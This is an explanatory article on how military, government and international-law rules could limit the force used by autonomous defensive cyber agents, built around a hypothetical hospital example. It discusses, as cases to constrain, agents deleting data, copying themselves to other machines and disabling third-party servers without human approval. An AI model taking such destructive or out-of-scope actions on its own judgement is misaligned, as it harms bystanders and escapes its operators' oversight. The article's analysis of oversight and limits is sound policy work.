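# Proportionality and Escalation Rules for Autonomous Defensive Cyber Agents

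## What are autonomous defensive cyber agents, and why do they need limits on force?

An autonomous defensive cyber agent is a program that watches a computer or network for signs of an intrusion, then chooses and carries out a response without asking a person to approve each action. Responses range from writing a log entry to shutting down a server. Security products have automatically blocked suspicious connections and quarantined suspicious files for decades. A defensive agent goes further by combining several actions into a plan, which it can revise during the attack. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, calls such software "a doer, not merely a watcher", though he grants that ordinary antivirus tools also act in some respects.

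"Force" here means how severely the agent interferes with machines and data, and so with the people who rely on them. Lawyers reserve the phrase "use of force" for something much more serious than most of what an agent does. The agent needs limits on force because it may be wrong about what it has detected, and even when it is right, its response may do more damage than the intruder would have.

### How an intrusion unfolds and how an agent answers it

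An intrusion usually takes several steps. The attacker first looks for a way in, such as an outdated program that faces the internet or an employee who will type a password into a fake login page. The way in is often a basic fault. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Jepson, who heads the team that tests clients' defences at CybaVerse, says his field commonly finds weak passwords, badly enforced login checks and general misconfiguration.

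After reaching one machine, the attacker installs malware (a hostile program), which typically contacts a server under the attacker's control and waits for commands. The attacker then looks for more passwords and for administrator rights, and uses them to move from machine to machine until one of them holds something valuable. The visible damage tends to come last, when the attacker copies the data out, alters it, or encrypts it and demands a ransom. At every stage, attackers generally route their traffic through servers they have rented or hijacked, so the address in the defender's logs usually belongs to somebody else.

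Each step in an attack leaves traces and gives the defender a chance to prevent later steps. Defenders have less and less time to do this. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in July 2026 that attackers with AI can finish in minutes some work that once took weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (2026).

Engineers often describe self-managing software as a loop of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Suppose a clerk's account logs in at three in the morning from a country the clerk has never visited, and starts opening thousands of files. In the monitoring step, the agent collects the login record, the list of opened files and the network traffic. It then analyses these by comparing them with known attack patterns and the account's usual behaviour, and concludes that someone has probably stolen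 the password, though it can never be quite certain. To plan a response, it considers options such as locking the account, ending the session or waiting for more evidence, predicts what each would do, and picks one. It executes that choice and returns to monitoring to check whether the account has stopped opening files.

Kott divides the agent's work into five functions. Sensing, planning and execution correspond to the loop. The other two are collaboration, with other agents or a human control centre, and learning from experience. Within planning, one component proposes responses. Another, the action selector, compares the proposals with the agent's goals and constraints, removes steps that do not fit and adds precautions. The action selector is a natural place for a limit on force because it works before the agent acts, though a separate rules engine (software that checks each proposed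 action) could do the same job.

But Kott also expects that when time runs short, the agent will skip this reasoning and fall back on simple "condition-action" rules of the form "if this happens, do that." It would then make its most urgent decisions without that reasoning, so whoever writes the rules has to build the limits into them beforehand. Learning creates another problem, because an agent that changes with experience may no longer behave as it did when it was approved.

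### What an agent can do, and whom it can hurt

The table sets out the main actions open to a defensive agent, roughly from mild to severe.

| Action | Effect | Who may suffer besides the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Log activity | Keeps a record for later study | Hardly anyone, though logs can hold private data |
| Block a connection or end a session | Closes one link between two machines | A legitimate user of that link |
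| Stop a program or lock an account | Halts one activity | Staff whose work depends on it |
| Isolate a server | Cuts the server off from the network | Everyone who uses the server |
| Delete files or software | Removes suspected malware | The owner, if the agent picks the wrong file |
| Act on an outside machine | Disables or alters somebody else's computer | Its owner and the owner's other customers |

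The order is only rough. Isolating a server may stop hundreds of people from working, but an engineer can reconnect it in a few minutes. Deleting one file might inconvenience only one person but be impossible to undo.

Only action on an outside machine reaches beyond the defender's own network, but an agent's other actions can also do harm. If an agent blocks access to a patient's record, a nurse cannot see there that the patient is allergic to penicillin. Kott wants agents aboard self-driving cars because criminals could seize control of a car at speed and no human team would respond in time. But an agent that stopped the wrong program in that car would also endanger its passengers.

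NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses very little by accidentally crashing a ward's computers, while a defender who does so causes the disruption they were supposed to prevent.

### The hospital and the rented server

In a hypothetical hospital, a defensive agent suspects that someone is attacking the patient records server it guards. The suspicious traffic arrives over an open session with a rented server abroad that the hospital does not own. The rented server also hosts the ordering site of a pharmacy that has no part in the attack.

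The agent has three responses available:

- It can cut the session. Both servers keep running, but the attacker may simply connect again.
- It can isolate the records server, which shuts out the attacker along with every doctor and nurse who needs a record.
- It can disable the foreign server, which closes that route and takes the pharmacy's ordering site down too. The attacker may rent another server the same day.

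The agent could mistake a contractor running a backup at an odd hour for an attacker. It could also be right about the attack but wrong about its source, if the rented server is only the nearest of several relays. *Positive identification* is the degree of certainty about a target that the agent must reach before acting against it. *Attribution* means establishing which person, group or state is responsible for an operation, as distinct from which machine it came through. The hospital can cut the session without attribution, but disabling a server in another country without it is harder to defend, since a foreign government may want to know whom the hospital thought it was fighting.

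Harm to the pharmacy's customers would be *collateral harm*, which is harm from a response to people or systems other than its target. The term also covers harm to the defender's own users, such as a patient who gets the wrong drug because the records were unavailable. Disabling the foreign server would be an aggressive form of *active defence*, a loose name for defensive measures beyond hardening and monitoring one's own systems. Decoys, such as a fake records server that wastes an intruder's time, are a mild form.

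### Necessity, proportionality and three kinds of "escalation"

Rules on force rely mainly on two requirements. *Necessity* requires that no milder available measure would stop the threat in time. *Proportionality* requires that the response not exceed a set limit. Bodies of law measure the response against different things, such as the injury the victim has suffered or the advantage the defender expects to gain, so the term "proportionality" means little without a stated test.

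A response can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose the attacker reconnects each time the agent cuts the session, and only isolating the records server will keep them out. Isolation is then necessary, but it could still be disproportionate if the attacker is after a list of appointments and a surgical team needs the records mid-operation. Or suppose the pharmacy's site is already down for maintenance, so disabling the foreign server would hurt hardly anyone. The harm might fall within any sensible limit, but the action would still be unnecessary if cutting the session was enough. The words "in time" also matter, because a patch that arrives tomorrow is a milder measure but won't stop an attacker who will finish tonight.

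"Escalation" causes more confusion than either of these terms because people in the field use it for three unrelated events. The first is a move up the *response ladder*, a list of permitted actions in order of severity with conditions for moving up or down. A defender does this by going from cutting the session to isolating the server. The second is a *referral*, in which the agent passes the decision to a person, such as the hospital's on-call engineer. The third is *conflict escalation*, an increase in the intensity or scope of a confrontation between states. This happens if the government of the country where the rented server is located treats its loss as a hostile act and retaliates.

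An instruction to "escalate if the attack continues" could mean that the agent should alert an engineer or that it should disable a machine abroad. Alerting an engineer lowers the risk of a wider conflict, while disabling the machine raises it.

People can also give *pre-authorisation*, which is approval before the attack for a class of actions under stated conditions. For example, the hospital's managers might allow the agent to cut any foreign session with the records server at night. Armed forces write similar orders, called *rules of engagement*, which state when, against what and with how much force a unit or system may act.

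### NATO's reference architecture

One of the first detailed designs for a defensive agent includes rules of engagement. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) presents this design, which came from a research group on defensive agents that NATO set up in 2016. A reference architecture is a template of functions and components that developers in different countries can use to build agents that work together. To the group's knowledge, nobody had yet built an agent with the full set of abilities.

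The group assumed a case in which malware has infected, or is suspected of infecting, a computer on a single military platform, such as a vehicle, ship or drone. Distant experts can give little help because the enemy is jamming the radio or the platform has to keep silent to avoid detection, and nobody on board has the skill or time to deal with the malware. The agent therefore has to find and destroy it mostly alone, and to hide while doing so, because the malware will try to find the agent. One appendix, "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA", gives a hypothetical timeline of agents' actions.

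Kott and colleagues allow the agent to take destructive actions, such as deleting or quarantining software, only on the computer where it resides, and only under rules of engagement. They accept that the agent's actions may still break a friendly computer, disable important software, or corrupt or delete important data. Designers should try to minimise that risk, and commanders have to weigh the remaining risk against the death or destruction that the enemy would cause if the agent did nothing. The design also provides for a remote controller who can observe, direct and modify the agent's actions when the link works.

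In the hospital, the limit on where the agent may act would stop it from disabling the foreign server. This would protect the pharmacy but not the patients, because an agent on the records server could wipe the disk without leaving its permitted territory. The patients' safety would depend entirely on the rules of engagement. The military justification also fits a hospital poorly. The group argues for letting agents act alone largely because communications may be broken, but a hospital can usually telephone someone who is able to decide.

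Kott's later overview extends the argument to civilian systems. He points out that human experts are scarce everywhere and that capable malware can block or fake the messages between a machine and a remote monitoring centre. He also says more about safety, noting that in exceptional cases the agent may need to contact a human controller, switch to a fail-safe mode or even destroy itself.

But the overview also loosens the limit on location. Kott allows the agent to move or copy itself to another friendly computer under exceptional and well-specified conditions. He denies that this makes it a virus, since it would spread only to authorised and cooperative machines. However, each copy has its own "computer where the agent resides", so if destructive action is lawful wherever the agent resides, every new copy adds a computer on which it is lawful.

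### Cyber Shield

The UK wants to deploy agents across the whole country. Security minister Dan Jarvis announced plans for a national cyber shield in April 2026, and in May the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, confirmed that the agency had drawn up a blueprint. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, published an outline on 7 July. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the programme pairs "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend them in real time.

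The NCSC named six functions that the system will need. Much of the list concerns finding and repairing flaws before anyone exploits them, for example by scanning British internet addresses and by discovering and mitigating vulnerabilities faster than people can. Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* describes a progression from identifying vulnerabilities and threats towards automated repair. Limits on force matter more for two other functions than for scanning. Agents in different organisations are to share information so that they can detect and contain intruders, and automated workflows are to block known malicious domains and networks at national scale.

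If one hospital's agent blocks traffic from the rented server, that hospital's staff lose access to the pharmacy's ordering site, but if a national system blocks the same address because of that agent's report, the pharmacy could lose customers across the country. This could happen without anyone touching a foreign machine, and if the original block was a mistake, the mistake would spread as fast as the report was shared.

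It is also unclear who will command the agents. The Record describes them as working under the control of the organisations that own the systems. Computer Weekly says they could either run national-level operations on behalf of the UK or act under the authority of individual organisations. The Stack's headline, *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*, refers to the national role. Owners, government bodies or regulators might set the limits on the agents' behaviour. A hospital that sets its own limits can forbid the agent to isolate the records server without a doctor's consent. A national operator might well prefer to isolate the server before getting consent, since an infected server in one hospital threatens others.

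The timetable has become vaguer as the plans have grown. In May, Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* gave five years as the target and named healthcare among the sectors the system would protect. The July outline had no dates, only a "test, iterate, scale" approach that begins with government and critical sectors. The Record noted at the time that automated scanning of British networks already existed in some form, but fully autonomous repair did not. In the autumn, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) allotted £60 million to the shield, including a £25 million challenge fund for British companies, and a further £70 million to a separate centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities.

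Critics have mostly doubted that the programme can deliver. Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep most organisations from defending themselves at anything near machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the findings of a large vulnerability scanner. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*, Jon Abbott, chief executive of ThreatAware, called the five-year horizon startling and urged companies to close basic gaps at once. All three work for security firms, which have an interest in what organisations buy. But the NCSC agrees with them on the main point, conceding "significant delivery challenges" of its own. In November, Galbraith (2026), in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem*, likewise judged that success would depend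 on execution as well as technology.

Almost none of this criticism addresses how strongly the agents may respond. Adjej came closest by asking for more detail on governance. The government has not provided that detail. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) includes response in the programme's purpose, along with detection and analysis, so the blue agents are meant to act as well as warn. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the Treasury gave neither a deployment date nor any indication of how far the tools would act without human oversight. It did promise to scope a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where organisations in critical infrastructure, the public sector and industry could try out agentic security tools.

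## How do military and government rules already grade defensive force?

The British government has not yet publicly settled how strongly its blue agents may respond. Armed forces have long had to set such limits for people, and the most detailed published rules come from the United States. Officials wrote them for soldiers and civil servants, who can use judgement where a rule is vague. Applying them to a defensive agent means working out which parts a program could check and which a person must judge.

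### Hostile acts, hostile intent and self-defence

US forces outside US territory follow the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005. That version was still current in 2020, according to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference book for US military lawyers. Parts of the rules are secret, but the general part on self-defence is public. The Department of Defense (2023) released a censored copy after a freedom-of-information request.

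Two of the purposes listed in the handbook apply equally well to software. Commanders may be unable to reach their superiors, so the rules set out in advance what national policy allows. The rules are also meant to stop US forces from provoking a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response of its own, which would escalate the conflict.

Force in self-defence requires either a hostile act or hostile intent. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property that the government has designated. It includes force that directly impedes the forces' mission. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force of the same kind. "Imminent" need not mean immediate. People at any level of command may decide whether a threat is imminent, using all the facts they know at the time.

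Once either trigger occurs, a unit's commander has both a right and an obligation to defend the unit and other US forces nearby. If there is time, the commander should warn the other side and let it withdraw. The rules then apply two tests under familiar names:

- *Necessity* exists when the other side commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent, and it lasts only as long as that behaviour continues.
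- *Proportionality* allows enough force to respond decisively, even if this exceeds what the attacker used, but the nature, duration and scope of the force should not exceed what is required.

The Standing Rules don't use the ordinary definitions of necessity and proportionality. Necessity requires only that there are grounds for force. Whether a milder measure would work is a question of proportionality, which compares the response with what it takes to stop the attacker. The rules also distinguish this test from efforts to limit collateral damage in offensive operations. The self-defence test does not include harm to bystanders, though US forces must still obey the law of armed conflict and military planners have separate methods for estimating that harm.

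This omission would matter a great deal in the hospital. If the attacker kept reconnecting, isolating the records server would be decisive and no more than required, so it would pass the test even while a surgeon needed the records. An agent that took its definition of proportionality from the Standing Rules would need a second limit to protect patients.

Hostile intent is also hard to turn into code. The sections on sea and air operations give examples of threatening behaviour, but each comes with the caution that "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent." Commanders must use their best judgement, drawing on intelligence, politics and what the other side's equipment can do. An agent that sees a contractor's backup at an odd hour has much less information. Even people have trouble with these definitions. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of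 Armed Conflict* (2021) partly blames imprecise wording in the 2005 rules for the dated and incomplete understanding of self-defence that many soldiers, commanders and military lawyers took on deployment.

The rules also allow force without either trigger. Once a competent authority declares a group hostile, US forces may engage its members because they belong to it, whatever they are doing. Security software does something similar when it drops all traffic from an address on a blocklist. But a soldier may not engage an enemy who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a blocklist has no natural equivalent of that limit. It would need something like an expiry date, since an attacker may give up a rented server within a day, and the list would still block the pharmacy.

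The rules also grade force by who may approve it. Commanders may generally use any lawful weapon or tactic for their mission unless it needs higher approval or a superior has restricted it. The companion rules for land defence and civil support inside the United States reverse this default, requiring the Secretary of Defense's permission for any weapon or tactic they do not already approve. The domestic default suits an agent better, because an agent that composes its own plans may come up with a harmful one that nobody thought to forbid.

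Under the Standing Rules, restrictions on a mission never limit a commander's right to defend the unit. Copying this rule would be dangerous if a designer treated the agent as a unit, because the agent's limits would lapse during an attack, when they are needed. The rules also let a commander limit self-defence by individual members of the unit. That is a better model for an agent, which has no life of its own to protect.

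### Inside and outside the network

The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-12*, the US armed forces' doctrine for organising and conducting cyberspace operations, grades defensive action mainly by where it takes place. The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition in 2022, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites as *Joint Cyberspace Operations*.

*Internal defensive measures* stay within the defended network. A standing order pre-authorises them on the military's own network, so operators can reroute traffic, restore a damaged system or isolate a machine without waiting for a new order. *Response actions* take place outside the defended network, usually abroad, and without the permission of the affected system's owner. Each one needs its own coordinated military order, and planners must carefully consider its scope, rules of engagement and measurable objectives.

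Some response actions may amount to a use of force and physically destroy enemy systems. This depends on factors such as whether open hostilities exist or are imminent, how certain the attribution is, how much damage the threat has done or may do, and national policy. Defensive measures outside the defended network are normally neither destructive nor lethal. They typically affect only the malicious activity, not the machine it comes from, and end when the threat stops. The doctrine calls them "countermeasures", a term that in military use covers anything that makes an enemy's activity less effective but has a narrower meaning in international law.

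In the hospital example, cutting the session and isolating the records server would both be internal measures. Disabling the rented server would be an unusually harsh response action because it shuts down a whole machine. Stopping only the attacker's program on that server would fit the doctrine better and spare the pharmacy, but the hospital would still be acting on someone else's computer.

A program can enforce this boundary fairly easily by checking each target's address against a list of the defender's own machines. NATO's reference architecture sets an even tighter boundary around the single computer where the agent runs. But location doesn't distinguish mild internal measures from severe ones, so the doctrine judges severity partly by side effects. A command may generally defend its own network unless doing so would compromise systems outside its responsibility, and a joint headquarters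 coordinates any defensive action that affects more than one command. A hospital could similarly let the agent act alone within one department but require it to refer any action that would interrupt another department.

Software could use the doctrine's terms for cyberspace attack with little change. To *degrade* a target means to reduce its function to a stated percentage of capacity. To *disrupt* it means to stop it completely for a time, normally with a planned start and end, and to *destroy* it means to stop it beyond repair. A program can follow an instruction such as "halve this connection's capacity for ten minutes", and an auditor can check the logs to see whether it did.

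The label "defensive" is less useful to a program because the doctrine classifies a mission by the intent of whoever ordered it, regardless of the actions or tools the forces use. Disabling the rented server could be part of a defensive or an offensive mission. An agent couldn't tell which by examining the action, so the order would have to state the purpose.

### Presidential Policy Directive 20

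President Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, as a top-secret document in 2012, and it leaked in 2013. It applied to operations by or on behalf of the US government, not to what a private hospital did for itself. To see how it worked, suppose the hospital with the suspicious session belongs to the US armed forces.

The directive sorts defensive action by whose machines it affects and whether their owners agree:

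- *Network defence* is protective activity on a computer or network by its owner or with the owner's consent. It involves no unauthorised access to anything.
- *Defensive cyber effects operations* (DCEO) are meant to manipulate, disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy something outside US government networks, in order to protect US national interests from an imminent threat, an ongoing attack or other malicious activity.
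- *Nonintrusive defensive countermeasures* are the mildest DCEO. They require no unauthorised access to the target and create only the minimum effects needed to mitigate the threat.

Cutting the session and isolating the records server are network defence. Breaking into the rented server to disable it would be a DCEO. A nonintrusive countermeasure might be to answer the attacker's tool so slowly that it stalls, which hinders an outside machine without entering it. Even for this mild category, the directive ordered the Secretary of Defense to draw up a multi-phase testing plan, with a legal review and an assessment of technical feasibility and operational risks.

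Officials could use a DCEO only when network defence or law enforcement was insufficient or could not be in place in time, and when no previously approved measure was more appropriate. They also had to use "the least intrusive methods feasible to mitigate a threat". Together these conditions come close to the ordinary meaning of necessity, which the Standing Rules leave out of their own definition. But the directive also let a committee of senior officials approve a DCEO that was not a last resort, if it was faster, more effective or more efficient than the alternatives and the advantage justified the risks.

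A program could apply the least-intrusive rule if somebody ranked the available methods for it, but the directive only separates methods that need unauthorised access from those that do not. Deleting one malicious file on the rented server and shutting down the whole machine both count as intrusive, with no ranking between them. Somebody would also have to decide what "feasible" means, since a milder method may take longer or fail more often.

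The president had to approve any cyber operation that was reasonably likely to have *significant consequences*. The definition covers five outcomes:

- deaths
- significant retaliation against the United States
- major property damage
- serious harm to US foreign policy
- serious harm to the US economy.

The head of the department conducting the operation decided whether any of these was likely. An agent might estimate some property damage from an inventory of the machines it would affect. Predicting retaliation requires knowing how a foreign government would interpret the operation, and the hospital's logs don't contain the relevant facts. A language model could make a prediction, but nobody could check it before the operation.

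The approval rule has a large gap when applied to defensive agents, because the directive's definition of cyber operations leaves out network defence. Isolating the military hospital's records server could therefore lead to a patient's death without requiring the president's approval, while a harmless intrusion abroad would have to satisfy the whole DCEO policy. That makes sense for a policy about foreign relations and other people's property, but it does little to protect a defender's own users.

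Other parts of the directive do more to protect bystanders. Before a DCEO, officials had to make all reasonable efforts to identify the adversary, the target's owner and location, and the people and organisations that might be harmed. For the rented server, this would mean trying to identify the pharmacy. The government also had to seek consent from the country where it expected effects, unless the president had approved military action, the government was acting in self-defence and gave notice afterwards, or the president decided that the need was great enough. An agent can look up an address in a registry within seconds, but the registry may list only the hosting company, not the pharmacy renting space from it.

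For persistent malicious activity, PPD-20 allowed responses to be authorised in advance, under criteria and procedures that departments would write and the president would approve. These responses had to be unlikely to cause significant consequences and had to use the minimum action required. They were allowed only if network defence or law enforcement had proved insufficient or could not arrive in time. This is the part of the directive that most resembles a rule set for an agent, because senior people settle the difficult questions once and others apply their answer to many similar cases.

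### Acting without the president's prior approval

An *Emergency Cyber Action* let the Secretary of Defense, or another department head with suitable authority, conduct a DCEO when there was no time to get presidential approval. The table lists the conditions. The last row applied only to actions likely to have effects inside the United States or to harm US networks or their defence.

| Condition | What a program could check | What somebody must judge |
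|---|---|---|
| An imminent threat or ongoing attack against national interests leaves no time for the president's approval | How fast the attack is moving and whether anyone has replied | Whether a threat is imminent and touches national interests |
| Self-defence under international law requires action to prevent imminent loss of life, or significant damage with enduring national impact on essential government functions, critical infrastructure or a military mission | Which systems are failing and what they support | Whether the legal right exists and how lasting the damage would be |
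| Network defence or law enforcement would be insufficient or too late, and no previously approved activity is more appropriate | Whether blocking and isolation have failed, and what else is on the approved list | What the police could achieve, and what is "more appropriate" |
| The action is reasonably likely not to have significant consequences | Known users and functions of the target machine | Retaliation, diplomatic damage and wider economic harm |
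| The action is meant to be nonlethal in purpose, action and consequence | Whether the target appears on a list of medical or safety systems | The purpose, and any indirect danger to life |
| Magnitude, scope and duration stay within what is necessary | Number of machines, time limit, and whether the attack has stopped | How much is necessary in the first place |
| Other departments have coordinated on the action, when practicable | Whether messages went out and answers came back | Whether waiting for an answer is practicable |
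| The action is consistent with the Constitution, other law and policy | Specific prohibitions that somebody has written as rules | How the law applies to a new case |
| The action follows the president's domestic procedures, and circumstances rule out network defence, law enforcement or military support to civil authorities that would prevent the harm | Whether the target is registered in the United States, and whether a procedure is on file | Whether any of that help would work in time |

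When the directive came out, the president had not yet approved all the criteria for domestic action. Until then, a department head needed the president's prior approval for such an action, or had to show that there was no time to get it and that the action met the other conditions. After any Emergency Cyber Action, the department head had to report to the president as soon as feasible. Other departments also had to be told as soon as possible if there had been no time to coordinate with them. An agent could send those reports automatically.

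A program can help with every row of the table but cannot settle any of them completely. It comes closest with the condition on magnitude, scope and duration, because it can enforce a limit set by a person. For example, a person might allow the agent to act on one machine for ten minutes, and the agent could then stop at that limit or as soon as the attack ended. A program is furthest from settling the conditions on law, foreign reaction and national damage.

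The test for significant consequences also changed in an emergency. An ordinary operation needed the president's approval if it was reasonably likely to have such consequences, while an emergency action had to be reasonably likely *not* to have them. If an official could not tell whether significant consequences were likely, the ordinary operation would not trigger the approval rule, but the emergency action would fail its test. A designer could copy the emergency test by making an agent refer a decision to a person whenever its estimate of harm is too uncertain, even if the most probable outcome is harmless.

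It also makes the emergency power narrower than its name suggests. An operation likely to have significant consequences still needed the president's approval, however fast the attack was moving. The power mainly waived that approval for operations with effects inside the United States, which otherwise needed it even when the expected consequences were small.

In the military hospital, disabling the rented server would probably not meet the conditions. If cutting the session keeps the attacker out, network defence is sufficient. If the attacker reconnects, isolating the records server might still work, though patients' care would suffer. If isolating it would also endanger lives, only the rented server is left, and the department head would have to consider whether the pharmacy's customers might go without medicine and how the foreign government would react. The condition about loss of life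 is also ambiguous, because "with enduring national impact" could apply only to damage or to deaths as well. On the second reading, a single patient's death would not be enough. A programmer has to choose one reading before any case arises, while a lawyer can argue for either when it does.

The directive required a department or agency head to make the emergency determination and direct the action, so a program could not have satisfied it even by checking every condition. The directive asked departments to propose "levels of delegation" for cyber operations, including responses to imminent threats, but it did not provide for software to make the emergency determination.

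### Too slow, then still too restrictive

President Donald Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). According to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*, critics had complained that the old process of consultation between departments needlessly delayed offensive operations, while its defenders thought it was an important way to account for a cyberattack's possible consequences. Grant Schneider, then the federal government's chief information security officer, called the new process "far more streamlined" and said it gave more authority to the people who needed to make the decisions, though departments could still deliberate together before an operation.

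Schneider also spoke of "operational success". WorkScoop mentions one reported operation from the period, in which US Cyber Command took a Russian troll farm offline on the eve of the 2018 midterm elections. A successful operation does not show that the old safeguards were unnecessary, because they were meant to prevent rare disasters. The complaint about delay also concerned offensive operations. PPD-20's process had never applied to network defence, so the directive's repeal is weak evidence that an agent guarding its own network needs looser rules.

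The newer rules drew a similar complaint. SC Media's *Lawmaker urges review of cyber engagement rules* reports that Don Bacon, chair of the House subcommittee on cyber operations, said overly restrictive policies still kept Cyber Command from responding effectively to attacks on critical infrastructure. Former and current defence officials called for simpler coordination between departments. Some analysts thought that clearer authorities, more transparency and automation could speed up decisions without giving up oversight.

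Bacon wanted the United States to start "imposing heavy costs" on attackers, a different aim from stopping an attack. In *JP 3-12*, defensive measures outside the network normally end when the threat does, which leaves little room for punishment. If a government decided that punishment deters later attacks, that would be a reason to change national policy on retaliation, but it would not justify letting a defensive agent continue after the attacker has gone.

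### The weapons directive and its cyber exclusion

The Pentagon has a separate policy for machines that select and engage targets, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, but it excludes cyber systems. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The January 2023 revision kept the exclusion, with the wording "cyberspace capabilities", as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) noted. The revision also called for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and understand. The directive did not hold defensive cyber agents to that standard, although military orders and the law still governed their use.

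The exclusion may not last. On 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security, gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping systems controllable and accountability clear. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. The deadline was 3 September, and the cyber exclusion in the 2023 text still applies unless an update has removed it.

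Senator Ruben Gallego worried that haste would weaken the policy. A week after the memorandum, he wrote to the Pentagon to ask how it would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force (Gallego, 2026). CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, much of which now runs on software. That would bring more software under the directive, but an agent that only guards a records server doesn't strike targets, so it could easily remain outside its scope.

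In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the Army Cyber Institute argue that rules of engagement, operational authorities and oversight requirements all assume a human decision-maker, and that governments will have to revisit them as agents act more independently. They do not conclude that a person must approve every action, citing research suggesting that AI can sometimes act in the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a human in the loop, and noting that it may avoid errors people make under stress. They also find that recent US executive orders encouraged the use of AI in cyber defence but created no new policies, laws or authorities for AI in cyber operations.

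## What does international law require of a response that reaches another country?

US doctrine binds American officials, but a foreign government whose server they disable will judge them by international law. That law comes mostly from treaties and from custom, meaning what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. Governments agree that it applies in cyberspace but disagree about much of the detail. Lawyers often start with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding account of how existing law applies to cyber operations, written by a group of experts at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia.

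International law mostly restrains states. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, explains that an operation counts as a state's own if a state organ, such as the army or an intelligence agency, carries it out, or if a private group does so on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Suppose a government runs both the hospital and its defensive agent.

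### Which responses are a breach at all?

Cutting the session and isolating the records server both take place on the government's own territory. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army's research centre, Haataja (2024) concludes that a state may let an agent block malicious foreign traffic in this way because the state is exercising power over its own equipment.

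Disabling the rented server has effects abroad, so it could breach the host country's sovereignty, which is its authority over its own territory. Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, thinks that more than trivial physical damage is clearly a breach, and that most experts would say the same of a permanent loss of function. A ten-minute shutdown is harder to classify. France said in 2019 that any effect another state produces on French territory by digital means is a breach. New Zealand does not go that far. The UK disagrees with France. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then its attorney general, denied that there was any separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace. The French government could therefore consider a British agent's response unlawful even if the British government considered it lawful.

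Two other rules set higher thresholds. The rule of *non-intervention* forbids a state to coerce another state on matters it may decide freely, such as its elections or foreign policy. Schmitt expects defensive action to breach this rule only rarely, since attacking another country's computers is not something a state may freely decide to do. The second rule, in the United Nations Charter, prohibits the *use of force*. Most states that have taken a position decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force by comparing its scale and effects with those of physical weapons.

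A government can sometimes justify a breach of international law. The table includes three possible justifications: self-defence, countermeasures and the plea of necessity. It also includes the law on the conduct of hostilities, which governs attacks during an armed conflict, and retorsion, which needs no justification because it is lawful.

| Body of law | When it applies | What limits the response | Must the state know who is responsible? |
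|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An armed attack | The force needed to stop the attack | Yes, though states disagree on whether the attacker must be a state |
| Conduct of hostilities | An armed conflict | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with expected military advantage | It must know that the target is military |
| Countermeasures | Another state's breach of international law | The injury suffered, and the aim of making that state comply | Yes, and it must be a state |
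| Plea of necessity | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | No other way to protect that interest, and no serious harm to another state's essential interests | No |
| Retorsion | Any unfriendly act | The response must itself be lawful | No |

### Self-defence and the conduct of hostilities

Self-defence permits force only against an *armed attack*, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) regards as the gravest form of force. The United States, however, claims the right to self-defence against any illegal use of force. Stroppa reports in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* that the Tallinn experts counted cyber operations that kill or seriously injure a number of people as armed attacks, excluded data theft, and disagreed about operations that do severe economic damage without physical harm. The hospital's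 intruder would not justify force merely by copying records, but might by altering them so that many patients got the wrong drugs.

Force used in self-defense must be necessary in the ordinary sense of the word. A state that can stop the attack with a firewall or a patch may therefore not use force, according to *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025). O'Meara adds that the state must direct force at the source of the attack. A self-copying worm would normally fail this requirement because it may spread to the machines of people who had nothing to do with the attack. If the state cannot establish who attacked, it may not use force at all.

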